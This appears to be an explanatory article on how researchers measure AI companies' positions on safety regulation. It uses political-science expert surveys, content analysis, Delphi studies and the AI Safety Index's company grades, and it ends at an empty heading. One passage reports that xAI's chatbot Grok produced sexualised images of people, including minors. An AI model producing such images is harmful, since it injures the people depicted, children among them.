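# Measuring AI developers' positions on safety and governance: expert surveys and content analysis

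## What a developer's position is and how a measurement of it is judged

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, that train and release general-purpose AI models. They take public positions on how dangerous the technology is, which precautions they should take and how governments should regulate them. Legislators, journalists and prospective employees want to know what these positions are, how they differ between companies and whether they have changed. But people within a company can disagree, and companies don't publish election programmes as parties do. Researchers therefore estimate a company's positions from outside, either by asking informed people to judge them or by coding text that the company and the press produce. Political scientists have long used both methods to study parties, and much of what is known about the methods' strengths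 and faults comes from that work.

### Position, salience, commitment and conduct

A position is where an organisation stands on a dimension, which is a defined question whose two ends a researcher can name. "Should the law require safety tests before the release of a powerful model?" defines a dimension, unlike "Is this company responsible?", because answers can run from outright opposition to full support. A developer whose policy staff urge a legislative committee to pass such a law has taken a position near the supportive end.

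Salience is how much attention an organisation gives a question, whatever side it takes. Two developers may back the same testing law equally firmly but differ in salience, because one supports it in every policy paper it issues and the other only in a single reply to a government consultation. In text analysis, salience is easily confused with position, because a count of mentions measures attention but not direction. Forty blog posts attacking a bill can produce the same count as forty supporting it.

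A commitment is a published statement that the organisation will do something, and conduct is what it does, including its lobbying, spending and releases. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) records an example of each from OpenAI in early 2023. The company had made a commitment by announcing that it planned to commission third-party audits of its models. Its conduct included commissioning the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test GPT-4 before release for risky behaviour such as persuasion and long-horizon planning. Neither shows whether OpenAI wanted the law to require audits of every developer.

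Researchers can also compare a company's conduct with its commitments, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) does. This comparison shows how well a company follows through, but not necessarily which policies it supports, since a company could break most of its promises and still favour strict legislation.

### Four dimensions and the trouble with one scale

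Four dimensions matter most for AI developers:

- Priority given to catastrophic risk, from treating mass-casualty misuse or loss of control over AI as speculation to making it the first concern of company policy.
- Willingness to pause, from refusing to halt development under any conditions to halting whenever tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities.
- Support for binding rules, from voluntary standards only to law with penalties.
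- National against state law, which in the United States means a choice between one federal regime that displaces state statutes and freedom for each state to legislate.

Adding these four dimensions into a single "pro-safety" score gives a result that is easy to interpret only if a company's place on one is a good guide to its place on the others, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. A developer may rank catastrophic risk above everything else and refuse to pause for that very reason, arguing that a less careful rival would take the lead. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey, participants listed this reasoning among the obstacles to better industry practice. The fourth dimension, preference for national or state law, is an even poorer guide to the others. A company that wants strict rules may want them from Congress so that they apply nationwide. A company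 that wants hardly any rules may also prefer Congress, in the hope that one weak federal law will override stronger state ones. Both would have the same position on this dimension despite their opposite views on binding rules.

Averaging scores across scales hides these differences. On four scales from 0 to 10, scores of 9, 1, 9 and 1 average to 5, and so do four scores of 5. Party researchers accept a similar loss when they use a single left–right scale, which König, Marbach and Osnabrügge (2013) describe as the most common choice and a simplification. Developers' positions on different issues may be as closely related as parties' positions are, but researchers can find that out only by measuring them separately.

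### Two methods from the study of parties

In an expert placement survey, researchers write a numbered scale with labelled ends, ask people who know the organisations well to place each one on it, and average the answers. Experts can draw on speeches, court filings, private conversations and years of watching a company lobby, so the method can cover organisations that publish little. However, nobody sees which evidence each expert used, or whether the expert used any beyond the company's reputation. An expert grading panel is similar, but a small group reads prepared evidence and grades each organisation.

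In content analysis, researchers choose documents, divide them into units such as sentences, apply a codebook (the written rules that coders follow) to every unit and turn the resulting counts into scores. Anyone with the documents and the codebook can repeat the analysis. Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011) call political text by far the most abundant source of data on policy positions, and list mass surveys, expert surveys, parliamentary votes and bill sponsorship as the alternatives. AI developers don't vote in parliament or sponsor bills, so measurements of their positions rely mostly on outside judgement and text.

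Political scientists developed the forms of expert survey and content analysis discussed here to measure the positions of political parties. König and colleagues name expert judgements and party manifestos as the two dominant sources in that field. The methods transfer imperfectly to companies because developers publish no close equivalent of a manifesto, which appears on a known date, covers most areas of policy and represents the whole party. The nearest equivalents are a developer's safety framework (a published policy on how it will test for and respond to catastrophic risks), its submissions to governments and its blog, which come out at irregular times and are written for different readers.

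### Reliability

The textbook chapter *Measuring the Social World* defines reliability as consistency. An expert survey is reliable if different experts, or the same experts a month later, give a company about the same position. A codebook is reliable if two coders working separately give the same sentence the same code. Researchers usually check this with a statistic, such as Krippendorff's alpha, that corrects for chance agreement.

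Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish random error, which scatters repeated measurements, from bias, which pushes them all in one direction. If the experts in a survey err independently, averaging the answers of a hundred of them cuts the random error to a tenth of a single expert's. Averaging does not reduce a bias they share, and people who follow AI policy may share one because they read the same news stories and often know one another. Close agreement among them may therefore reflect either good information about a company or only a common, possibly mistaken, impression of it.

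### From a concept to a score

Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what its makers claim it captures. Adcock and Collier divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is the range of meanings that people attach to a term. The researcher chooses one explicit formulation from that range, which Adcock and Collier call the systematized concept, though "defined concept" is easier to remember. Indicators are the scoring procedures, and scores are the results for each case. Their running example is democracy, with Mexico before 2000 as an imagined case, and the right-hand column applies the levels to AI developers.

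| Level | Democracy | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | "Democracy" in every sense people give the word | "Taking AI safety seriously" |
| Defined concept | A specific list of procedures, such as free elections with universal suffrage | Support for a law that makes developers test for catastrophic risks before release |
| Indicator | An index from 0 to 10 with scoring rules | A 0–10 question for experts, or the balance of supportive and hostile sentences in policy submissions |
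| Score | Mexico before 2000: 5 | Developer X: 7 |

Their main advice is to judge scores against the defined concept and to argue about the background concept separately. For example, a critic might object to Developer X's score of 7 because the company lobbied against a state testing bill. If the researcher defined the concept as support for testing laws at any level of government, the critic has found a fault in the measurement. If the definition covered only national law, the critic is objecting to the choice of concept, and surveying more experts won't resolve the objection. Many disputes over company rankings probably arise in this second way, because each side means something different by "safety".

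Scores can also lead researchers to revise a concept. Some civilian governments in Central and South America scored well on procedural measures of democracy because they held fairly free elections, even though the armed forces kept whole areas of policy out of civilian control. Scholars responded by adding a requirement that elected governments have effective power to rule. A measure of support for binding rules may need a similar revision if a developer praises regulation in general but opposes every bill that reaches a vote.

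### Content, convergent and predictive validity

Content validity is the degree to which an indicator covers all of the defined concept and nothing else. Adcock and Collier cite Paxton's finding that several leading scholars defined democracy to include universal suffrage and then used indicators that measured only male suffrage. They also cite the objection that Vanhanen's index of democracy, which used the vote share of all parties except the largest, partly measured the structure of the party system. An index of a developer's support for binding rules would miss part of the concept if it covered the developer's blog but not its letters to legislators, and would include something else if it gave points for published safety research.

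To test convergent validity, a researcher checks whether different indicators of the same concept agree. In *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2021) compared estimates of parties' positions from a survey of party elites, expert surveys and manifestos. They found that left–right estimates from elites and experts were more congruent than those from manifestos. Agreement is weaker evidence when the indicators share a source. If experts form their view of a company from its blog posts, and coders code those same posts, the two measures will agree because both reflect how the company describes itself.

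The companion check, discriminant validation, tests whether indicators of *different* concepts agree less than indicators of the same concept. If experts' scores for priority given to catastrophic risk track their scores for support for binding rules almost perfectly, then either developers that hold one position also tend to hold the other, or the experts are reporting one general impression twice. Statistics alone can't show which explanation is right. Bollen, another of Adcock and Collier's examples, found that indicators of political liberties and of democratic rule did not separate in his data, so he combined them in one measure but kept the conceptual distinction. The check is harder for AI because there are few developers to compare. With seven, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so researchers have to rely heavily on detailed knowledge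 of each company.

A measurement has predictive validity if its scores predict the outcomes they should. For instance, developers that score high on support for binding rules should tend to lobby in favour of an actual bill that would impose them. This test is attractive because lobbying is partly observable, but a failed prediction is ambiguous because the measurement may be poor, or it may have correctly captured a stated position that the company then acted against. Adcock and Collier warn that tests relying on an accepted causal claim can be circular. A researcher who validates a measure of stated positions by assuming that those positions predict lobbying cannot then use the measure to show that they do. Adcock and Collier also note that such tests need a well-established causal claim, but the study of AI developers has few.

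Validity also depends on setting. A question about federal versus state law has a clear meaning for a company in California but hardly any for one in Hangzhou. A middling score for the Hangzhou company might mean only that the experts lacked evidence. Researchers can also look in the wrong place. Skocpol argued that the United States had seemed late to adopt social welfare because scholars searched for European-style programmes and overlooked veterans' benefits and support for mothers. Similarly, a developer that seems silent on regulation may be writing at length to agencies instead of on its website.

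### Experts' own opinions are not developers' positions

A survey can be well made and still not measure developers' positions. In April and May 2023, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 51 replied. AGI labs are companies, here including Microsoft and Meta, that are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The average rating over all statements was 1.39, and 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that labs should assess risks before deployment, evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and commission third-party audits. These ratings measure what the experts think labs should do, but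 they are easy to misread as the labs' own positions because the survey involves experts, AI companies and numbered scales.

Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, and their average agreement of 1.54 was higher than that of respondents from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). Respondents rated what labs *should* do and, according to the appendix, did not represent their organisations, so these scores don't show that the labs themselves endorse the practices. The survey was anonymous, with no results for individual companies. The lab employees were also not a balanced sample of labs. Of the 33 respondents who let the researchers print their names, eleven listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their invitation list probably favoured people they already knew, and they suspect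 that abstract wording raised agreement. For example, it is easy to agree that labs should pause when they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" if nobody has specified which capabilities those are.

The answers to particular statements are another reason to distrust a single pro-safety scale. Lab employees were the most favourable group overall, yet they supported pausing less than the other respondents did (1.4 against 1.9). On notifying a state actor before deployment, they averaged 0.5, against 1.0 in civil society and 1.5 in academia. None of these differences reached statistical significance, and the groups were small, so they are at most hints, and only about the views of individual people.

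The survey is still useful for measuring developers' positions, because researchers can build dimensions from its 50 statements. The list is incomplete, since respondents proposed another 50 practices they thought were missing. To measure a developer's position with one of these statements, a researcher would have to ask the experts where OpenAI or Meta stands on third-party audits, instead of what the experts themselves think of such audits.

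## Asking experts to place organisations on scales

For decades, political scientists have asked experts to place parties on scales, and two of their surveys serve as models here. An international team of academics has run the Chapel Hill Expert Survey on European parties every few years since 1999. *Measuring party positions in Europe* (Bakker, de Vries and colleagues, 2012) reports placements of 237 parties in 28 countries for 2010. The 2019 wave had 421 experts and covered 277 parties (Chapel Hill Expert Survey codebook, 2020), and *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on Political Party Positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) extended the series to 2024. The other survey has a wider reach. For *Party Policy in Modern Democracies*, Benoit and Laver (2006) surveyed experts in 47 countries in 2003 and 2004.

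No published survey appears to place named AI developers on scales in this way, though a small or recent one may exist. The AI Safety Index is different because its small panel grades companies rather than placing their positions on scales. The evidence on how well placement works therefore comes from surveys of political parties.

### Choosing the experts

The researcher first decides who counts as an expert. Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability and Validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill Expert Surveys*, approached professional researchers who had published on a country's parties or on European integration. They left out graduate students, party officials and journalists, and usually found at least a dozen people per country. Of the 629 experts contacted for the 2002 wave, 39.7% replied, as did 42.9% of the 632 contacted for 2006 and 34.9% of the 1,044 contacted for 2010.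 The 2010 rate ranged from about 20% in Slovenia to 67% in Spain and Switzerland. The team kept a country only if at least four experts completed the questionnaire, which excluded Estonia in 2002 because none of the twelve experts there completed it.

A similar rule for AI developers would exclude the companies' own staff. Former employees and academics whose research a developer funds are harder cases, because they may know the company best but also have reasons to flatter or punish it. Excluding all of them might leave too few experts. However, someone who follows AI policy could place most of the leading developers, whereas a specialist on Danish parties usually can't place Portuguese ones. Forty experts could therefore yield nearly forty placements of each company, compared with an average of eight to ten experts per question in the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill waves.

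What experts can know also depends on the organisation. Hooghe and colleagues argue that placing a party takes specialised but not confidential knowledge, because parties try to make their positions known to voters. They accept that only a handful of observers may be competent to judge when the relevant events happen in private. AI developers probably fall between these cases. They publish policy papers, but only the people who attended a meeting may know what a developer's lobbyists asked for there.

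### Wording the question

Chapel Hill questions specify whose position the expert should judge, over what period, and what the ends of the scale mean. The main question on Europe concerns the position of the party *leadership* over the course of a stated year, from 1 (strongly opposed to European integration) to 7 (strongly in favour). For the economic left–right scale, the team first explains that parties on the right want lower taxes, less regulation and a leaner welfare state, and that parties on the left want an active government. An invented question for AI developers on the same pattern might read:

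> Some developers support a national law that would require safety tests before the release of powerful AI models. Others oppose one. Where did the leadership of each company stand over the course of 2025? (0 = strongly opposed, 5 = neutral, 10 = strongly in favour)

If the question doesn't specify the organisation's "leadership", one expert might judge the chief executive and another the safety researchers who post online. Experts might also average over a period in which the organisation changed its position if the question doesn't specify a year. The Irish Greens moved from 2.3 on the seven-point Europe scale in 1999 to 5.0 in 2010, so an undated answer near the middle could have described a position the party held in neither year.

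A full year may be too long a period for a single rating of an AI developer, since a company can oppose a bill in spring and accept an amended version in autumn. Shorter periods are feasible because an expert survey doesn't have to wait for an election or a manifesto. Between April and June 2023, 217 political scientists placed 274 parties on policies related to the war in Ukraine for the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (2023). A researcher could survey experts just as quickly after a vote on a major AI bill.

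The end points need as much care. In one Chapel Hill question, 0 means that a party strongly favours improving public services and 10 that it strongly favours reducing taxes. The scale forces a choice between the two, though a party might want both. This format suits national against state law, where one may displace the other, but it would work badly for voluntary standards against binding law, because a developer can sincerely support both.

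### Letting experts skip

Experts also need a way to say that they don't know. Without one, a respondent who has never heard a company discuss testing laws may tick 5, and the researcher will mistake ignorance for neutrality. The Chapel Hill team told respondents to skip unfamiliar parties and questions they couldn't answer, and said it preferred an incomplete questionnaire to none. In 2006 an average of 8.3 experts answered the core questions, and 7.2 answered the more specific ones about European Union policies.

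Letting experts skip questions doesn't solve the problem if they overestimate what they know. The 2002 questionnaire asked which of eight European issues each party was internally divided on, and the answers were so unreliable that Hooghe and colleagues dropped the item. Many outsiders might answer a similar question about which departments of an AI company disagree about pausing development, but few would have good grounds for their answers.

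### Turning placements into scores

In the following invented example, seven experts place two developers on the question about testing laws.

| Expert | Developer A | Developer B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Mean | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.63 | 1.15 | 0.82 |

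Developer B scores two points higher on average. The researcher calculates the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how much it would vary between one set of seven experts and another. If she treats the two columns as unrelated, the standard error is √(1.63²/7 + 1.15²/7) = 0.76, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.4 to 3.6. The interval lies just above zero, so the ratings are barely enough to say that the companies differ.

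But the two columns are related because the same experts filled in both. Expert 7 gives every organisation high numbers and expert 1 gives low ones, yet all seven put B above A. Subtracting each expert's placement of A from their placement of B removes the effect of their tendency to score high or low. This gives the gap a standard error of 0.82/√7 = 0.31 and narrows the interval to between 1.2 and 2.8.

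The smaller error applies only to the comparison. Developer A's score of 4 has a standard error of 0.62 and a 95% interval from about 2.5 to 5.5, so the experts' ratings are too imprecise to show whether A mildly supports testing laws or opposes them. Surveys of this kind will often establish the order of companies on a scale more reliably than their exact positions.

Skipped answers can also distort the averages. If expert 7 had left B blank, B's mean would have fallen to 5.7 and the gap to 1.7. If expert 7 had left A blank instead, the gap would have grown to 2.5. The gap would have changed in both cases without any expert changing their mind about either company. A simple safeguard is to compare two companies using only the experts who placed both, which gives a gap of 2.2 in either case.

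The researcher must also choose an average. The median, or middle answer, is 4 for A and 6 for B, the same as the mean. If expert 7 had put A at 10, the mean would have risen to 4.4 and the median would have stayed at 4. Hooghe and colleagues found that the choice made little difference for the parties in their survey. An average designed to resist outlying answers correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the simple mean.

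### Reporting the spread

A mean of 5 can come from seven experts who all answered 5 or from a group split between 1 and 9, so the researcher should publish the standard deviation too. On scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation among Chapel Hill experts in 2006 was 0.10 for a party's general left–right position, 0.14 for its position on European integration and 0.23 for how important integration was to the party. Experts seem to have agreed less about the importance of integration to parties than about their positions on it, although the importance question had only four answer options, which may have exaggerated the difference.

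Hooghe and colleagues then examined what predicts disagreement among experts. Experts agreed more about large parties and parties with extreme positions. On Europe, they also agreed more when the issue was salient to the party and less when the party was internally divided. Disagreement also varied between questions within a country. Bakker and colleagues report that in Ireland in 2010, the average standard deviation was 1.00 on the general left–right scale but 2.36 on the economic one. If developers resemble parties in this respect, placements will be least reliable for small companies, companies that rarely discuss regulation and companies whose staff disagree in public.

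### How reliable an average is

An average of several experts is more reliable than one expert's answer, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single judge, k is the number of judges, and R is the reliability of their average. The researcher can estimate r from the correlation between two experts' placements of the same organisations. If r is 0.5, seven judges give R = 3.5/4 = 0.875. Nine judges would raise R to 0.90, but reaching 0.95 would take nineteen.

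The formula assumes that experts err independently, and it fails when they make the same error. Suppose that the variance in one expert's placements consists of 3 units from real differences between companies, 1 unit from mistaken impressions that all the experts share, and 4 units from errors unique to that expert. Two experts' placements then correlate at (3 + 1)/8 = 0.5, because both the real differences and the shared mistakes produce agreement. Spearman–Brown again gives 0.875 for seven experts. Averaging cuts the individual error from 4 units to 4/7, or 0.57, but doesn't reduce the shared error, so real differences account for only 3/4.57, or 66%, of the variance in the averages. Even with a thousand experts, that figure would stay below 75%, although the formula would give a reliability of 0.999.

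Hooghe and colleagues used factor analysis, which estimates what several measures have in common, on the 2002 placements of 72 West European parties on European integration. They combined the Chapel Hill scores with Benoit and Laver's scores and two scores from coded manifestos. The reliability of the Chapel Hill scores was 0.97, and a similar analysis of 48 post-communist parties gave 0.99. Benoit and Laver's scores had a loading (a correlation with the common factor) of 0.915, which squares to a reliability of about 0.84. These figures measure how closely each survey follows the common factor. If both groups of experts misjudged the same parties in the same direction, the factor would include some of their mistake.

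Comparing the two surveys directly involves fewer assumptions. Their placements correlated at 0.87 both for the 72 parties on the powers of the European Parliament and for 42 parties on joining the European Union. That is high, particularly since the questions were worded differently and one survey used a 7-point scale and the other a 20-point one. Whitefield (2007) expected two separate surveys to diverge in post-communist Europe, where party systems were young, but found a remarkable overlap.

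Hooghe and colleagues consider it logically possible but implausible that all these experts are wrong together. Few names appeared on both their list and another survey team's, and after they removed the factor common to all the measures, the residuals were only weakly correlated, at 0.3 or less. The small overlap in names shows that the surveys did not simply question the same people twice. The low correlations are weaker evidence, because removing the common factor would also remove any error shared by all the measures. Comparisons with coded texts are a better check, since coders don't rely on a party's reputation in the way that experts may.

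### What the experts are judging

The political scientist Ian Budge, whom Ecker and colleagues list among the critics of expert data, asked whether experts who place a party are judging what it says, what it does or its reputation. If one expert judges speeches and another judges votes in parliament, their average mixes two quantities. Hooghe and colleagues, following Marks and Steenbergen's *Evaluating Expert Judgements*, read a large standard deviation as a possible sign of this. A small one doesn't rule out a problem, because experts can agree on a reputation that is ten years out of date.

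Bakker and colleagues treat the mixture as an advantage, because a placement then combines what a party says with what it does. That is reasonable if the researcher wants an overall summary. But a developer whose chief executive calls for testing laws while its lobbyists work against them might get a 5, which describes neither its statements nor its lobbying. The researcher also couldn't use that score to test whether stated positions predict lobbying, because some experts would already have taken the lobbying into account.

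Specifying the year and the leadership narrows what experts judge but does not tell them which evidence to use. An expert survey could ask separately about what an AI developer's leadership said in public and what the company asked legislators to do. Researchers could also ask experts to name the main evidence behind each placement. This would lengthen the questionnaire and probably lower the response rate, but it would show which scores are based on documents and which on general impressions.

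### Experts' own politics

Luigi Curini and other political scientists have examined whether experts' own political views affect where they place parties. A left-wing academic, for example, might see a moderate conservative party as further right than it is. According to Hooghe and colleagues, Benoit and Laver tested for this by comparing, for each of 387 parties, the placements of experts who were sympathetic, neutral or unsympathetic to it. Unsympathetic experts gave significantly more extreme scores to only seven parties, all of them populist right or conservative-national.

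The result suggests that large distortions were rare, but only a limited number of experts placed each party, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. More importantly, the test compares experts with one another and therefore needs some who like the party. If nearly every academic in a country dislikes it, their placements may all be too extreme, and the comparison will not reveal the bias.

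Experts on AI policy disagree sharply about catastrophic risk, which makes bias both more likely and easier to detect. An expert who thinks the danger is urgent may see a developer's support for voluntary standards as obstruction, while a sceptic may see the same policy as moderate. Researchers could ask experts to place themselves on each scale, then compare the two camps' placements of each company. If both camps place a company at about 3 on average, their own views probably have little effect on the score. If one camp's average is 2 and the other's is 6, researchers should report the two figures separately, because the overall average would depend mostly on how many people from each camp replied.

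### Different readings of the scale

Two experts can agree about a company and still choose different numbers, as experts 1 and 7 may have done in the invented example. De la Cerda calls this differential item functioning, which occurs when experts perceive a scale differently because of where they live or who they are. It is hard to detect in party surveys because experts usually judge only the parties of their own country. A 7 from a Swedish expert and a 7 from a Polish expert might stand for different positions, and the researcher can't tell unless both groups have placed some of the same parties.

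The Chapel Hill team's solution is the anchoring vignette, a short description of a hypothetical party that every expert places along with the real ones. Since every expert reads the same description, differences in where they place it show differences in how they use the scale. For AI, the vignette might describe an imaginary developer that publishes its test results and supports a national testing law but opposes fines for breaking it. Suppose expert 1 places this developer at 3 and expert 7 places it at 8. Expert 1 put the real developer A at 2 and expert 7 put it at 7, so both think A is one point less supportive than the imaginary developer, and the five-point gap between their ratings of A comes from how they use the scale.

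They still disagree about developer B, which expert 1 places two points above the vignette and expert 7 places level with it. They may hold different views of B, or expert 7 may have had too little room at the top of the scale to place B higher. A second vignette, describing a much less supportive company, would help to show whether expert 7 also places companies closer together than expert 1 does. Both corrections assume that experts understand the descriptions in the same way and apply the same standards to imaginary companies as to real ones.

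If every expert places every developer, comparing developers within each expert's answers already removes that expert's general tendency to score high or low, as the 0.31 standard error showed. Vignettes would be most useful where different experts judge different developers. If specialists on China placed Chinese developers and specialists on the United States placed American ones, the same problem would arise as with the Swedish and Polish parties.

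### Delphi rounds

Experts in the Chapel Hill survey answer once and separately, while those in a Delphi study answer several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, which ran from September to November 2025. The experts rated types of actor, such as developers of general-purpose AI, rather than named companies, so the study didn't measure any developer's position, though its design could be used to do so.

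To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. In the first round they rated only the risks they knew about and could add written reasons. The researchers then sent them histograms of the ratings, the written reasons and summaries of those reasons, and invited them to revise their answers. A third round repeated the process, and 214 people completed all three. For questions about which actors were vulnerable or responsible, respondents used a five-point scale with a "don't know" option.

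Saeri and colleagues declared consensus on those questions only if at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% equalled it. In a panel of seven, all seven would have to be within one point of the median and at least five would have to choose it. To rate the severity of each risk, participants instead divided 100 percentage points among five levels. A placement survey could use the same method. An expert who was unsure about a developer could spread the points across ratings from 3 to 8, whereas a single rating of 5 would not show that uncertainty.

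The rounds help most when experts disagree because some of them lack information. One participant might know of a letter in which a company opposed a testing bill, and the others could correct their placements after reading about it. Anonymity helps them judge the letter on its merits rather than by the seniority of the person who mentioned it.

But once experts have seen one another's answers, their placements are no longer independent, so the Spearman–Brown formula doesn't apply to the later rounds. If expert 7 in the invented example saw the histogram and moved developer A from 7 to 5 just to avoid standing out, the standard deviation would fall from 1.63 to 1.11 even though no one had learned anything about the company. Researchers who use the method should therefore publish both the first-round and final placements, with the reasons experts gave for changing them.

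## Expert panels that grade AI developers

The main expert panel that grades AI developers is the one behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose reviewers judge how responsibly each company behaves. The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI, and campaigns for restrictions on the most advanced systems. It published its first index in late 2024, two more in 2025, and the fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, in July 2026.

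### From evidence to grade

The Institute's staff first choose the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, they consulted a public leaderboard of model performance, considered which companies were still investing in leading models, and required at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. They chose nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

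The Institute's staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Most of it came from company documents, interviews, testimony, benchmark results and news reports that had appeared by 3 June 2026. To fill gaps, they also emailed each company a questionnaire in April. Its 34 questions cover whistleblowing (16), external testing before release (6), the company's internal use of its models (3), and safety practices, frameworks and teams (9). The Institute publishes the answers in full.

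For each domain, the staff prepared a grading sheet that defined each indicator, explained why it mattered and set out what they had found about each company. Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Each reviewer gave every company one letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise, and could add comments. The sheets briefly described each letter grade as an absolute standard, so a reviewer could fail every company. The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.

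The Institute converts letter grades to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus). It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers gave a company B, C and C for Current Harms, its domain score would be 2.33, or a C+. The domains count equally, although Information Sharing has ten indicators and Safety Frameworks has four.

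### Scores since 2025

The table combines the 2026 results with those from the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). For Winter 2025, it includes only the letter grades that the Institute reprinted in 2026.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
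| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | D | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | D | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The Institute seems to round scores down when it assigns letter grades. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+. The 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard but a C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists OpenAI's grade as a C, which is consistent with rounding down.

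Rounding also hides differences within domains. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in the sixth, yet its overall score is 0.01 lower. This can happen because the Institute averages the numerical scores behind the letter grades. It did not publish those scores for the 2026 domains, so outsiders can't see in which domains Z.ai scored higher.

Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These movements are hard to interpret because the index changed over the same period. The Current Harms domain gained two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use. xAI's grade in that domain fell from D+ in Summer 2025 to F a year later, and reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. The grade may have fallen because xAI's record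 worsened, because the new indicators covered more of it, or both. The indicator on lobbying also moved from Governance and Accountability to Information Sharing after Summer 2025, so grades in those two domains aren't fully comparable between the two years.

The panel also changed. Only four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had served in Summer 2025, and a strict newcomer could lower every company's score. But uniform strictness wouldn't explain why xAI went from 0.17 points ahead of Meta to 0.67 points behind it, unless the newcomers were especially strict with xAI.

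### The indicators that concern positions

Most of the 37 indicators concern practice or model performance, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, watermarks its models' output or does well on safety benchmarks. Four concern positions, at least in part:

- Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations covers what a company has said and done about particular laws.
- Existential Safety Strategy covers whether it has published a plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including when it would halt development.
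- Extreme-Risk Transparency and Engagement covers whether its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe.
- Endorsement of the Superintelligence Statement covers support for an open letter of October 2025. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

These indicators have little effect on the overall score. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, Policy Engagement would determine a sixtieth of the total, because it is one of ten indicators in Information Sharing. A company that went from F to A on it, by supporting every safety bill it once opposed, would gain only 0.07 points. All four indicators together would determine about 9% of the total. Press coverage can give a different impression. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the Winter 2025 edition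 under a headline that called it "an existential safety index", although existential safety is only one of six domains.

The Information Sharing grade combines disclosure with advocacy, so it doesn't measure position either. To get an A, a company must both disclose detailed information and advocate stronger standards. Reviewers who agree on every fact about a company could still grade it differently. If a company discloses everything but lobbies against every bill, a reviewer who weights the two parts equally would give it a C, and one who gives disclosure 80% of the weight would give it a B.

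The evidence sheets are more useful than the grades for measuring positions. On SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires large developers to commission annual independent audits, the Policy Engagement sheet lists Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters. It records opposition from a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, and no public stance from xAI. A researcher could use these entries to place the companies on support for binding rules, but would have to decide separately how far the trade association's position represents its members' positions. The grades don't show the difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both received a B- for Information Sharing.

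The sheets still need careful reading. The same sheet lists OpenAI as having "no public stance" on SB 53, a California transparency law, yet reviewers criticised the company for opposing it. They may have had in mind a letter, also on the sheet, in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal and international frameworks instead of adding state requirements, or relied on outside knowledge. The published comments don't show which.

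Grades can move in the opposite direction from a developer's position. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made any delay depend partly on Anthropic's lead over its competitors. One reviewer judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic received a B- for Safety Frameworks, the highest grade of any company and up from a C in Summer 2025. Reviewers gave it credit for detailed thresholds and outside reviews. The 2025 edition had taken its assessment of the frameworks from another nonprofit, SaferAI. Anyone who read the grade as a measure of willingness to pause would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had become more willing.

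### How far one reviewer can move a score

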